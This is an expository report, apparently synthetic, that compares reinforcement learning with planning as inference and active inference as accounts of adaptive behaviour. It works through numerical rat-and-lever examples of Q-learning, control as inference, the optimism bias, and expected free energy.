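# Planning as inference versus reinforcement learning as explanations of adaptive behaviour

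## What are the two explanations, and what do they disagree about?

Animals, people and some machines change what they do when their circumstances change, mostly in ways that serve their goals. A rat learns which lever yields food, and stops pressing it once the food makes the rat ill. Psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists call this adaptive behaviour and explain it in two main ways. According to reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a reward signal which actions bring the most reward over time. According to planning as inference, an agent has a probability model of how the world produces what it observes, and uses it to infer which actions would make the outcomes it wants probable. The most ambitious version of planning as inference is active inference, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others have developed over about twenty years. It treats perception,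 learning and action as a single process of inference.

Many authors treat planning as inference and reinforcement learning as competing explanations. The disagreement is partly real and partly the result of treating several separate questions as one. The formal set-up makes it easier to tell these two parts apart.

### The decision problem

Most work on either side starts by modelling decisions as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition probability p(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward R(s, a), which is a single number. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and action. For a rat in a test box, the actions might be pressing a lever and grooming, with a reward of 1 for a food pellet and 0 for anything else.

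A policy is a mapping from states to actions. For each state it gives one action, or a probability for each action. How good a policy is depends on the reward it collects over time. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, writes this total, the return, as

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and for 0.84 after 17, so the agent has a slight reason to hurry. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the whole interaction ends at the next step. The value of a state, V(s), is the return an agent can expect from there onward. Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a first.

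Agents rarely start out with these values, so they have to estimate them. The best-known method, Q-learning, corrects a stored number after every action:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The term in brackets is the prediction error, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, minus the value the agent had stored. The learning rate α sets how much of this error is added to the stored value. The agent usually picks the action with the highest stored Q, but occasionally picks at random to keep exploring. The rule doesn't use transition probabilities, because the agent observes the next state and reward directly. Methods of this kind are called model-free. A model-based method learns the transitions and rewards, and uses them to compute what to do.

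Often an agent cannot observe the state directly. In a maze, for example, it may see a door that could be in any of a dozen places. A partially observed Markov decision process accounts for this by treating observations as products of a hidden state. The agent keeps a belief state, which is a probability for each hidden state given everything it has seen, and the policy maps belief states to actions. This solves the problem in principle, but Murphy calls the exact computation "wildly intractable", so in practice everyone approximates it.

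### The generative model

Updating a belief state takes Bayes' rule. Suppose a light above the rat's lever comes on in 90 per cent of trials when the food dispenser is full and in 20 per cent when it is empty, and suppose the dispenser is full half the time. The prior is the belief before any evidence, here 0.5. The likelihood is the probability of the observation under each hidden state, here 0.9 and 0.2. The posterior is the belief afterwards:

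p(full | light) = p(light | full) p(full) / p(light) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82

The prior and likelihood together form a generative model, so called because it can generate imaginary observations by drawing a hidden state and then an observation given that state. If the model includes transitions that depend on actions, it also covers what would follow from each possible action. The denominator in Bayes' rule is hard to compute because it is a sum over every hidden possibility. The engineer Bert de Vries gives the example of a small model with 80 unknown quantities, each with ten possible values, for which the sum has 10⁸⁰ terms. Active inference therefore uses an approximation called variational free energy, a computable upper bound on how improbable the observations are under the model.

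An active inference agent's generative model is usually a partially observed Markov decision process, as Friston, Da Costa, Tschantz and colleagues (2025) set out in *Active inference and artificial reasoning*. Reinforcement learning uses the same mathematical object, but normally to describe the environment. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) distinguishes the generative process, which is the environment, from the generative model, which belongs to the agent and may be wrong.

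### A lever and a spoiled food

A rat has learned that pressing a lever gives a pellet, and its stored value for pressing is 1. An experimenter then lets it eat the same pellets away from the lever and makes it sick afterwards, so the pellets become worthless to it. Will the rat still press the lever when it comes back?

The meal in the other place doesn't change a Q-learner's value for pressing, because the update changes only the value of the action just taken. The value falls only when the rat presses and tastes the pellet. A press ends the trial, so the update includes no value for a next state, and with a learning rate of 0.2, each worthless pellet multiplies the stored value by 0.8. The value falls from 1 to 0.8, then 0.64, then 0.51, and reaches about 0.11 after ten presses. If grooming has a stored value of 0.3, the rat presses six more times before grooming has the higher value.

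An agent with a model instead stores the probability of each outcome after a press and, separately, the worth of each outcome. It multiplies the two when it needs them. The value of a press is 1 × 1 = 1 before the illness and 1 × 0 = 0 afterwards, even if the agent has not pressed again. An agent that plans by inference adjusts just as fast, because once it no longer wants a pellet, the outcomes it does want give it no reason to press.

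The speed depends on what has changed, however. If the pellets stay good but the lever stops delivering them, the model itself is out of date. Active inference agents commonly learn such probabilities by counting how often events occur together, as Da Costa and colleagues (2020) describe in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*. An agent that has counted 100 pellets from 100 presses, and then gets nothing from the next ten, still puts the chance of a pellet at about 0.91. By then, the Q-learner's value for pressing has fallen to 0.11. A richer model, with a hidden state for "the dispenser has broken", would catch up much sooner, but somebody or something has to put that state into the model. A model makes an agent flexible about the changes it represents separately, but perhaps not about others.

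Psychologists have used devaluation experiments of this design to test whether real rats behave as if they use the stored number or do the multiplication.

### Three questions inside one slogan

The contrast between planning as inference and reinforcement learning involves at least three separate choices, and knowing which option an agent uses for one does not settle which it uses for the others.

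Model-free reinforcement learners have no model of their environment. Da Costa and colleagues say that these learners learn a state-action mapping from cached values, without considering future transitions, and that every active inference agent is model-based. *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) describes "most practical" active inference agents as model-based.

*Does the agent compute its action now, or read it from storage?* An agent with a model can do either. In model-based reinforcement learning, Murphy explains, the agent first learns the transitions and rewards, and can then either search ahead from its present state or work out a whole policy from the model in advance. *Model-Based RL* (2026), lecture slides from McGill University, likewise shows an agent using experience to learn a model, and the model to improve a stored value function or policy. In the lever example, a rat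 could replay ten imaginary presses overnight, using its model and the pellet's new value. By morning its stored value for pressing would be 0.11, though it had not touched the lever. It would then read its action from storage, but to an observer its behaviour would look as flexible as a planner's. Planning as inference has a similar method, amortised inference, which trains a function to give the answer to an inference problem directly.

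The two explanations represent goals differently. In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a reward as a number. An active inference agent has a preference prior, a probability distribution over the states or observations it aims to bring about. The difference is smaller than it looks, because, as Da Costa and colleagues point out, one can read the logarithm of such a prior as a reward function, and vice versa. For example, a reward of 1 for a pellet and 0 for no pellet becomes, after exponentiating and rescaling, a preference prior of 0.73 and 0.27. The conversion doesn't settle where the numbers come from or what else enters the agent's score. Active inference adds a good deal to that score through its expected free energy, which favours plans the agent would learn from.

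| | Is there a model? | Computed now or stored? | What are the goals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free reinforcement learning | No | Stored | Rewards |
| Model-based reinforcement learning | Yes | Either | Rewards |
| Planning as inference | Yes | Usually computed now | A desired outcome, or rewards turned into probabilities |
| Active inference | Yes | Usually computed now | Preferred states or observations |

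Planning as inference has two entries in the last column because one branch of it keeps rewards. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) showed that a generalised form of reinforcement learning, which favours both reward and randomness in the agent's choices, is equivalent to probabilistic inference. The inference is exact when the results of actions are certain and approximate when they depend partly on chance.

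Model-based reinforcement learning, in the second row of the table, causes most of the confusion because it belongs to both camps. It is reinforcement learning by definition because it maximises reward. But *Active Inference and Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes its algorithms as learning a generative model of the decision process and a model of reward, which is most of what an inference theorist asks for. An experiment showing that an animal uses a model is therefore evidence against model-free learning as a full account of that animal, but not against reinforcement learning in general. Similarly, habits are not in themselves evidence against active inference, because an active inference agent's score for a plan may include a prior that favours certain plans whatever their predicted outcomes.

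### What each side claims at its boldest

Reinforcement learning rests on the reward hypothesis, which Murphy quotes from the computer scientist Richard Sutton. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single received number. (The "reward is enough" hypothesis is a close relative.) Murphy rightly remarks that the truth of the hypothesis depends on what one means by goals and purposes, which makes it rather less striking. As an explanation of behaviour, it is attractive because it assumes little. An agent can learn to act well from only experience and one number, and it needs a model only where a model helps, such as when experience is hard to obtain, because model-free methods can need a great many trials.

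*Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (de Vries, 2026) presents one of the boldest versions of the inference view. It argues that perception, learning, planning and control all amount to minimising variational free energy under one generative model, and that choosing what to do requires no further principle. De Vries opens by suggesting that a team of toddlers would probably beat the world-champion humanoid robots at football. He adds that the footballer Kylian Mbappé uses no explicit knowledge of control theory or reinforcement learning. That is true, but Mbappé presumably uses no explicit knowledge of variational inference either, so the example doesn't favour one explanation over the other.

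De Vries objects that reinforcement learning needs a human designer to write the reward function, and writing one that produces the right behaviour across everything a robot may meet is notoriously hard. The agent also has no principled way to resolve doubts about whether its reward function is correct, because the function is not part of its inference. He also objects that reinforcement learning usually adds its handling of uncertainty and its drive to explore as extras, rather than making them part of the core objective. He concedes that Bayesian reinforcement learning, control under partial observation and methods with built-in curiosity all represent uncertainty or support exploration.

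The complaint about reward functions is weaker than it first appears. De Vries replaces the reward function with a preference model whose parameters the agent learns from experience, and he counts removing the separate layer of reward design as an advantage. But he later notes that his discussion has so far assumed a practitioner who specifies the generative model, including the preferences. A designer therefore still specifies what the agent prefers, using a probability distribution instead of a number. The point about doubt is stronger, since an agent could at least be uncertain about preferences inside a probability model and revise them.

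The other half of the comparison concerns architecture. In de Vries's description, a conventional robot combines a neural network for vision, a planner that searches ahead, a low-level motor controller and a separate learning algorithm, each with its own mathematics, and failures occur where these parts connect. An active inference agent would use one kind of computation throughout. This is a good argument against modular robots but a weaker one against reinforcement learning, whose definition doesn't require these modules. REINFORCE, one of the standard methods in Murphy's survey, learns only a policy. De Vries also calls the engineering case for active inference "largely unvalidated", with most of the claimed advantages shown only in small experiments.

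### Two meanings of "policy"

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a mapping from states to actions, but in active inference papers the word usually means a fixed sequence of future actions. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* (2026) defines it in those words, and de Vries reports the same usage. This report uses "policy" in the reinforcement learning sense and calls a fixed sequence of actions a "plan", even where the cited paper calls it a policy.

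A fixed plan and a policy can yield different average rewards. In the example of the light above the lever, if the effort of each press subtracts 0.3 from the rat's reward, the plan "look at the light, then press" yields 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 on average, because the rat presses whatever the light shows. The policy "press only if the light is on" yields 0.285, because the rat doesn't press on most of the trials when the dispenser is empty. An agent can recover much of the difference by making a new plan after every observation, as active inference agents generally do. But if it scores only fixed sequences, it will still underestimate the reward that looking at the light makes possible.

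Da Costa and colleagues consider it an advantage of active inference that it defines policies as sequences of actions rather than mappings from states to actions. They argue that the best action in a given state may depend on what came before, and that exploring and then exploiting is clearly better than the reverse. This is a valid objection to policies defined over states of the world. But a policy defined over belief states can already take earlier events into account, because exploring changes the belief state and so can change the action the policy selects.

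## How can an agent choose actions by inference?

In the last section, a rat used Bayes' rule to work out from a light whether a food dispenser was full. It can also use the rule to reason about the future. Suppose the rat knows where it is now and takes it as given that it will be eating a pellet a minute from now. With a model of how places, movements and pellets are connected, it can compute which movements probably lie in between. Toussaint's *Probabilistic inference as a model of planned behavior* calls an assumed future event of this kind a "mental observation". His example is a walker who passes an advertisement for ice cream and imagines eating one. The walker treats eating the ice cream as given and infers the steps that lead to it.

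### From goal states to rewards

The idea goes back to the 1980s. As Toussaint recounts, researchers working on influence diagrams (graphs of decision problems) replaced the utility of an outcome with the probability of a "success event" so they could use inference methods to make decisions. Attias (2003), in *Planning by Probabilistic Inference*, extended this to sequences of actions. He treated the actions as hidden variables with prior probabilities and computed their posterior given that the agent reaches a goal state within a set number of steps.

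Attias's method had two limits. It needed the number of steps to be fixed in advance, and it produced a plan, the most probable sequence of actions given success, which need not be the behaviour with the highest expected reward. Raiko and Tornio independently arrived at the same method and called it "optimistic inference control". The gamble below shows why the name fits.

Toussaint and Storkey (2006), in *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*, removed both limits. They treated reward as a yes-or-no event, and let the size of a reward set the probability of a yes. To avoid fixing the number of steps, they imagined a whole family of worlds, each of which ends after some number of steps T and pays out only at its end. The prior probability of each T is (1 − γ)γᵀ, where γ is the discount factor. The probability of reward under a policy π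 then comes out as

P(reward | s₀, π) = (1 − γ) V(s₀)

where V(s₀) is the ordinary value of the starting state under that policy. The policy that makes reward most probable is therefore exactly the policy with the highest expected return.

In 2012 the psychologist Matthew Botvinick and Toussaint brought the idea to cognitive science in *Planning as inference*. They noted that researchers had a good account of habits, based on prediction errors, but nothing comparable for goal-directed choice. They proposed that planning uses the same operation as perception. On the Bayesian account of vision, the brain infers causes from their effects on the eye. In planning, it would assume a reward and infer the actions that lead to it. Solway and Botvinick had already built a neural network along these lines.

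The proposal is simpler because it uses one kind of computation instead of two, but simplicity is weak evidence that the brain works this way. Botvinick and Toussaint acknowledge that most of the work so far was theoretical, and that the next step was to find predictions that would distinguish the idea from its rivals. They also point out that people cannot evaluate every possible future, and suggest that people might approximate the inference by sampling a few.

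### One cycle of the method

In a simple example of this inference, a rat stands at a junction. If it turns left, it ends up in the left arm with probability 0.9 and in the right arm with probability 0.1. Turning right reverses these probabilities. In either arm, the rat can press a lever or groom. Pressing the lever brings food with probability 0.8 in the left arm and 0.4 in the right, and grooming never brings food.

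These probabilities make up the model. The agent also needs a starting policy, which can be to choose every action at random. It then assumes that food arrives.

The agent next passes messages, which are sets of numbers, between neighbouring parts of the model. Forward messages start from the present and give the probability of reaching each state under the current policy. Here, that probability is 0.5 for each arm. Backward messages start from the reward and give the probability of food from each point. A rat that presses half the time gets food with probability 0.4 in the left arm and 0.2 in the right. One step further back, these values give a probability of 0.38 after a left turn and 0.22 after a right turn.

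Multiplying the two kinds of message and rescaling gives the posterior. If food arrives, the probability that the rat was in the left arm is 0.2 / 0.3, or about 0.67. The same calculation for actions gives a left turn a probability of 0.63. Pressing has a probability of 1 because grooming never brings food.

The agent uses these action probabilities as its new policy and repeats the cycle. The probability of turning left rises to 0.75, then 0.84, then 0.90, and approaches 1. Botvinick and Toussaint note that repeated cycles of this sort converge on the optimal policy.

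A single pass is not enough. Toussaint explains that the best action now depends on what the agent will do later, and the first pass treats those later actions as random. Suppose the right arm gave food with probability 0.5 whatever the rat did there. The first pass would favour turning right, by 0.49 to 0.41, although a rat that always presses does better on the left. The second pass corrects this because by then the policy in the left arm is to press.

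In reinforcement learning terms, the backward messages are values, and the cycle of computing values and then improving the policy is policy iteration. Toussaint and Storkey show that planning by inference is effectively equivalent to policy iteration when the inference is exact. In their experiments they used a greedier update that switches at once to the best action in each state, as policy iteration normally does. An animal that planned this way would end up making the same choices as one that ran policy iteration, so we could not tell from its choices alone which method it was using.

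They also tested the method on a maze of 100 by 100 squares, in which a fifth of the moves went astray at random. It needed fewer look-ups of the transition model than two standard algorithms, because the forward messages allowed it to skip squares the agent was unlikely to visit. They warn against overstating this advantage, since one could add a forward pass to the standard algorithms too. Toussaint later joked that they had introduced "a rather fancy, complicated new theory" and ended up with a classical algorithm. He expected the benefits to come in harder problems, where approximate inference has no classical equivalent. For example, he reports that it took about a second to find a near-optimal solution for a 200-step reaching movement by a robot with 30 degrees of freedom.

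### Optimality as the exponential of reward

Control as inference, the version that machine learning researchers mostly use, deals differently with rewards that arrive at many steps. Levine gives every step a yes-or-no variable O, which stands for "this step was optimal", and sets its probability to the exponential of the reward:

p(O = 1 | s, a) = exp(r(s, a))

A probability cannot exceed 1, so the rewards have to be zero or negative. One can always arrange this by subtracting the largest possible reward from all of them, which leaves the result of the inference unchanged. The agent then assumes that O = 1 at every step. Exponentials of separate rewards multiply into the exponential of their sum, so the posterior probability of a trajectory τ, a sequence of states and actions, is

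p(τ | every step optimal) ∝ p(τ) × exp(total reward along τ)

Suppose first that the result of each action is certain and that the agent has no prior preference among actions. Then p(τ) is the same for every possible trajectory, and the trajectory with the most reward is the most probable. A trajectory with one unit less reward is about 2.7 times less probable.

The backward message β(s, a) is now the probability that every step from here on is optimal, if the agent takes action a in state s. Taking logarithms turns the messages into something like values:

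Q(s, a) = log β(s, a)

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Levine calls these values "soft" because the second line is a softened maximum. If two actions have Q values of 1 and 2, V is 2.31, a little above the larger Q value, and the agent takes the better action with probability 0.73. If the Q values are 10 and 20, V is almost exactly 20 and the agent almost always takes the better action. The agent maximises reward plus the entropy of its policy. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when one option is certain, and log n when n options are equally probable. The larger the rewards, the less the entropy matters, and in the limit the agent does ordinary reinforcement learning. Researchers often control this by dividing every reward by a temperature α.

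As long as results are certain, the soft values follow the same recursion as ordinary ones, Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′). When chance affects the next state, the recursion becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[exp V(s′)]

where E is the average over the possible next states. An ordinary planner would simply average V(s′). Here the agent averages the exponentials and takes the logarithm afterwards, so a single very good outcome can outweigh many bad ones.

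### Why the agent gambles

Suppose an agent chooses once between two acts. A safe act always gives a reward of 1. A risky act gives 5 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, so it is worth 0.5 on average, half as much as the safe one. If both acts have the same prior probability, conditioning on optimality gives them the weights

safe: e¹ ≈ 2.72

risky: 0.1 × e⁵ + 0.9 × e⁰ ≈ 15.74

and the posterior probability of the risky act is 15.74 / 18.46, or about 0.85.

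The arithmetic is correct, but it gives the probability that the agent took the risky act given that things turned out well, which is the wrong probability for choosing an action. Perhaps most people who became rich overnight had bought a lottery ticket, but that is a poor reason to buy one, because few people who buy tickets become rich.

The error arises because conditioning on an optimal outcome raises the agent's probability of winning the gamble from 0.1 to 0.94. Levine explains that the agent in effect assumes it can influence chance, with a penalty that grows with the distance from the true probabilities. In this example the penalty is 1.96. With the improved odds, the risky act would bring 4.71 on average, and subtracting the penalty gives its soft value of 2.75 (2.76 before rounding). Its true value is 0.5. An agent that chose actions according to this posterior would expect a reward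 of about 4.2 but receive about 0.6 on average.

Levine corrects this by holding the chance probabilities fixed during inference, so only the policy can change. The recursion then uses the plain average of V(s′). The weights become e⁰·⁵ ≈ 1.65 for the risky act and 2.72 for the safe one, and the probability of the risky act falls to about 0.38. He calls this fix "a bit unsatisfying" because it departs from standard inference on the model.

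The fix also removes part of the idea's appeal. Toussaint had praised the inference approach for hardly needing to distinguish actions from other variables, since the agent fixes some variables and computes all the rest in the same way. The gamble shows that a planner does need the distinction, because it can choose its actions to suit the goal but not the outcomes of chance events, and Bayes' rule by itself doesn't separate the two.

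An agent that cares only about average reward should never take the risky act, so a probability of 0.38 is still too high. The remaining probability comes from the entropy bonus, and lowering the temperature α reduces it. With α at 0.2, the probability falls to about 0.08. Without the fix, lowering the temperature to 0.2 instead makes the agent take the risky act almost every time.

The flaw comes from the exponential, so other ways of conditioning on reward can avoid it. In Toussaint and Storkey's scheme, the probability of a yes is proportional to the reward. Dividing the rewards by 5 gives the safe act a 0.2 probability of a yes and the risky act 0.1. The probability of choosing the risky act is then 1/3 after the first cycle, 1/5 after the second, 1/9 after the third, and so on towards zero. The exponential makes it easy to condition on every step at once, but it also gives a lucky outcome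 far more weight than its share of the average.

Tolpin (2026), in *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, avoids the problem by treating the policy as the unknown to be inferred. He gives each policy a weight equal to the exponential of its expected return. Since he averages over chance before taking the exponential, luck cannot inflate the weight. In the gamble this also gives 0.38, but the two methods differ when the agent can return to a state. In one of his examples, the first action ends the episode with a reward of 1, and the second gives nothing and has an even chance of leaving the agent where it was. Tolpin's method chooses the first action with probability 0.73. The entropy-seeking agent chooses it with probability 0.55, because the second action may give it another random choice and so another entropy bonus.

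The algorithm can also reintroduce the optimism. Tolpin's program simulates ten candidate runs at a time and favours those that collect more reward. He tried it on a slippery grid where the shortest path to the goal passes a swamp. The program mostly learned to step away from the swamp first when all ten runs shared the same random slips, but it often took the short path when each run had its own. This is probably because it then favoured some policies whose runs were lucky.

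### Which type of inference is planning?

By the 2020s, researchers were using "planning as inference" to mean several different computations. *What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) compares them in a single framework. Marginal inference, the kind used in the gamble, sums over all possible sequences of states and actions. Maximum a posteriori (MAP) inference finds the most probable sequence. Marginal MAP finds the best fixed plan after averaging over the states that might follow.

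One can write each of these as a search for a distribution q over states and actions that maximises

F(q) = (1/λ) × [ E_q( log P(states | actions) + λ × total reward ) + H(q) ]

where λ is a positive number, the risk parameter. The types differ only in the entropy term H(q).

| Type of inference | Entropy added at each step | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | H(s′, a given s) | A total over all sequences |
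| Planning | H(s′ given s, a) | The best policy |
| Marginal MAP | H(s′, a given s) − H(a) | The best fixed plan |
| MAP | 0 | The single most probable sequence |

All except MAP also include the entropy of the first state. The planning entropy in full is therefore

H(s₁) + Σₜ H(sₜ₊₁ given sₜ, aₜ)

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues proved that, of the terms in the table, only this one makes the maximum of F equal the best result any policy can achieve, measured as (1/λ) log E[exp(λ × total reward)]. Planning is therefore a distinct type of inference, and the best policy is q(a | s) at that maximum.

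The objective of marginal inference exceeds that of planning inference by H(a given s), which measures the spread of the agent's own choices. This extra term causes mistakes even when outcomes are certain. Suppose one room has ten levers that each pay 1, and another has ten levers of which one pays 2 and the rest nothing. The agent knows what each lever pays. With λ at 1, marginal inference values the first room at 3.30 and the second at 2.80, because the first has more levers that pay fairly well. Planning inference values them at 1 and 2.

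The agent's choice also depends on the risk parameter, λ. The risky act in the gamble is worth 2.76 with λ at 1, 1.50 at 0.5 and 0.63 at 0.1. As λ approaches zero, the act's value approaches its true average, 0.5. The safe act is always worth 1, so the agent prefers it only when λ is below about 0.3. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) credits the entropy correction with solving the problem of optimistic inference. In this gamble, however, the correction is not enough, because planning inference with λ at 1 still takes the risky act every time, and only a small λ prevents this.

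The zero limit works because F also equals the expected reward minus a penalty for any difference between q's chance probabilities and the true ones, where the penalty is divided by λ. As λ shrinks, the penalty for assuming good luck grows without bound, so q has to use the true probabilities. The restriction Levine imposed by hand therefore follows from the limit. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues show that Levine's corrected method is this limit plus an entropy bonus for the policy.

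For an ordinary Markov decision process, planning inference is again a textbook algorithm, value iteration, which computes values by working back from the end. The backward messages take the value of the best action, where marginal inference would sum over actions. One sweep backward and one forward give the exact answer. The inference approach helps when the state has many parts. Thirty on-off switches have about a billion joint states, too many to list in practice, but messages between the individual switches remain manageable. The researchers call their approximate method for such cases value belief propagation, and it is not guaranteed to converge.

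They first tested value belief propagation on 5,000 random problems small enough to solve exactly. When the outcomes of actions were highly random, it chose better actions than every other type of inference, even when the others were computed exactly. When outcomes were nearly certain, exact MAP and marginal MAP did better. This fits the theoretical result that MAP, marginal MAP and planning inference agree when outcomes are certain. The main disadvantage of value belief propagation is then its approximation error.

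A second test examined the difference between a plan and a policy. An agent had to be at a goal location on the last of seven time steps, but each visit to the goal moved it to a random other location, so it could not know in advance which final move it would need. It could also turn a control down until any move would lead to the goal, but this cut the reward from 1 to 0.33. An agent using value belief propagation left the control alone, chose its final move after seeing where it was, and earned 1. An idealised marginal MAP planner used its first five actions to turn the control down and earned 0.33. MAP inference averaged about 0.13.

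The marginal MAP planner made a new plan at every step but still failed because it scored only fixed sequences of actions, as in the example of the light above the lever.

The third test used six domains from a 2011 planning competition, with ten problems in each. The planning methods were competitive with the best rivals in the four domains that were nearly deterministic. In the two noisier ones, which simulate a computer network and the Game of Life, they clearly beat SOGBOFA-LC, a strong planner that approximates marginal MAP. None of the domains was as random as the problems on which value belief propagation had dominated in the first test. Every program received the true transition probabilities, so the test didn't measure how well the methods would plan with a model learned from experience.

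Active inference has the same problem. Nuijten and colleagues show that minimising variational free energy on a model with a preference prior is only marginal inference. Adding terms for information gain changes what the agent seeks, but the computation is planning only if it also includes the correction from Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues. In three grid worlds, agents with both additions did better than agents that lacked either.

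## How does active inference make an agent seek information as well as goals?

An animal that does not know where its food is will often do best to find out before it commits to a plan. Most of the methods in the last section score behaviour by reward alone, so looking around improves the score only if the planner can foresee how it will use what it learns. An active inference agent also values learning for its own sake, because it scores each plan by its expected free energy. This score extends into the future a quantity that the agent uses to interpret what it has already seen.

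### Variational free energy

The rat that sees a light above its lever has a model with a joint probability p(o, s) for each observation o and hidden state s. Its belief about the state is a distribution q(s), which it can adjust. The variational free energy of that belief is

F = E_q[ ln q(s) − ln p(o, s) ]

where E_q is an average over states weighted by q. Since p(o, s) = p(s | o) p(o), the same quantity equals

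F = KL( q(s) ‖ p(s | o) ) − ln p(o)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. F therefore cannot fall below −ln p(o), the surprise of the observation, and equals it only when q is the exact posterior. The agent can thus approximate Bayes' rule by adjusting q until F stops falling, without computing the enormous sum in the rule's denominator.

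In the rat's model, the light comes on with probability 0.55, so the surprise of seeing it is −ln 0.55, or about 0.60. If the rat ignores the light and keeps the probability that the dispenser is full at 0.5, F is 0.86. As the rat raises that probability to 0.82, F falls to its minimum of 0.60.

Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, also write F in a third way:

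F = KL( q(s) ‖ p(s) ) − E_q[ ln p(o | s) ]

The last term measures how well the belief accounts for the observation. The KL term is the distance between the belief and the prior, and it increases free energy. An agent that minimises free energy when interpreting the present therefore avoids changing its belief more than the evidence requires. In planning, active inference instead rewards large changes of belief, and the dispute over its derivation centres on this reversal.

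### Expected free energy

An agent that scores a plan u has no future observations yet, so it averages over the ones it predicts. It also has to bring in its goals, and does so by replacing its honest prediction of the observations with the preference prior p̃(o):

G(u) = E[ ln q(s | u) − ln p̃(o, s) ], with p̃(o, s) = p̃(o) q(s | o, u)

Here q(s | u) is the agent's prediction of the state under the plan, and q(s | o, u) is what it would believe after also seeing o. Splitting the logarithm gives

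G(u) = −E[ ln p̃(o) ] − E[ KL( q(s | o, u) ‖ q(s | u) ) ]

The first term measures how undesirable the expected observations are to the agent, on average. The second is the information gain, which is how far, on average, the new observation would move the agent's belief. The agent looks for a plan with a low G, and information gain lowers G, so it counts in a plan's favour.

Information gain also equals the entropy of the predicted observations minus the entropy that would remain if the agent knew the state. Substituting this into G gives the other common form:

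G(u) = KL( q(o | u) ‖ p̃(o) ) + E[ H(o | s) ]

Active inference researchers call the KL term risk, because it measures the mismatch between predicted and preferred observations. They call the entropy term ambiguity, which is high when observations would be unpredictable even to an agent that knew the hidden state, as with random static on a screen.

An agent may also be unsure of fixed features of its world, such as how often a lever works. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) therefore lists two kinds of information gain: "salience" for information about states and "novelty" for information about the model's parameters.

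### A cue worth visiting

Suppose a rat is in a maze where food is equally likely to be in the left or right arm, and the rat cannot leave an arm after entering it. A cue in a neutral place shows which arm has the food. The rat's log preferences are 0 for food, −2 for a neutral place and −6 for an empty arm. Turning these into probabilities that add up to 1 would raise every score by the same amount. Over one step, the options score as follows.

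| | Average cost | Information gain | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit the cue | 2 | 0.69 | 1.31 |
| Stay put | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Guess an arm | 3 | 0.69 | 2.31 |

The 0.69 is ln 2, the information gained by learning which of two equally likely possibilities is true. Guessing an arm is as informative as the cue, but its average outcome is worse. A pure reward maximiser that looks one step ahead considers only the first column, so it is indifferent between the cue and staying put. Active inference agents commonly choose plans with probabilities proportional to e to the power −G, and an agent that does so would pick the cue exactly twice as often as staying.

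In the other form, the cue has a risk of 1.31 and no ambiguity. Its risk is lower than that of staying put because the rat might see either of two signals at the cue, and predictions spread over both are closer to its preferences. If the cue were right only 80 per cent of the time, the risk would be the same but the ambiguity would be 0.50, for a total of 1.81. The information gain would fall to 0.19, so the form that uses information gain would give the same total.

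The two forms agree because the preferences are about observations. Some papers place preferences on hidden states instead and compute the risk over states. In this example, staying put would then also score 1.31, because the rat's uncertainty about the side of the food would spread out its predicted states wherever it went. The rat would have no reason to prefer the cue unless its model treated the side as a parameter and its score included novelty. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) notes that definitions of expected free energy differ in which part of the model the preferences replace, and calls the choice a convention rather than a consequence of the framework.

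### Why the goal has to be a prior over observations

Control as inference also turns goals into probabilities, using the reward for each step to set the probability that the step counts as optimal, but it does not reward the agent for gaining information. *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) traced this difference from active inference to where the goal enters the model.

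Any joint distribution over states and observations factors in two ways. An active inference agent writes it as p̃(o) q(s | o, u), with its goal in the prior over observations. The expression inside the average is then

ln q(s | u) − ln q(s | o, u) − ln p̃(o)

The first two terms compare the agent's belief before and after the observation, and their average is the negative of the information gain.

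If the goal enters as a likelihood, the joint distribution is p̃(o | s) q(s | u), and the expression becomes

ln q(s | u) − ln q(s | u) − ln p̃(o | s)

The belief terms now cancel, and only the cost remains. The rat's scores are 2 for the cue, 2 for staying put and 3 for a guess. Control as inference is an example of this second case because its optimality variable is a likelihood, the probability of "optimal" given a state and an action.

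Control as inference instead has the entropy bonus for varied actions. With the correction for optimism from the last section, and the left and right arms as separate actions, the rat would visit the cue 37 per cent of the time and stay put equally often. Millidge and colleagues therefore describe exploration as random in control as inference and directed in active inference. They also note that active inference has the disadvantage of mixing the agent's goals into its model of the world, whereas control as inference keeps the goals separate from an unbiased model.

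*Active Inference or Control as Inference* (Imohiosen, Watson and Peters, 2020) argues that the two frameworks are equivalent when the cost depends on observations, and that the optimality variable is only a more general way of writing a cost. But its version of active inference treats the desired observation as data, as if the agent had already seen it. An agent that knows what it will observe has no expected information gain. The equivalence holds for active inference without its information term, so it doesn't contradict Millidge and colleagues.

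### How reinforcement learners explore

The one-step comparison is unfair to reinforcement learning, which is meant to maximise reward over time. Over two steps, a rat that plans over its beliefs can foresee that reading the cue will let it enter the correct arm next, which costs 2 in the first step and 0 in the second. Staying put first costs at least 4, and guessing first costs 6 on average because the rat may be stuck in an empty arm for both steps. The rat therefore visits the cue first, without any special reward for information.

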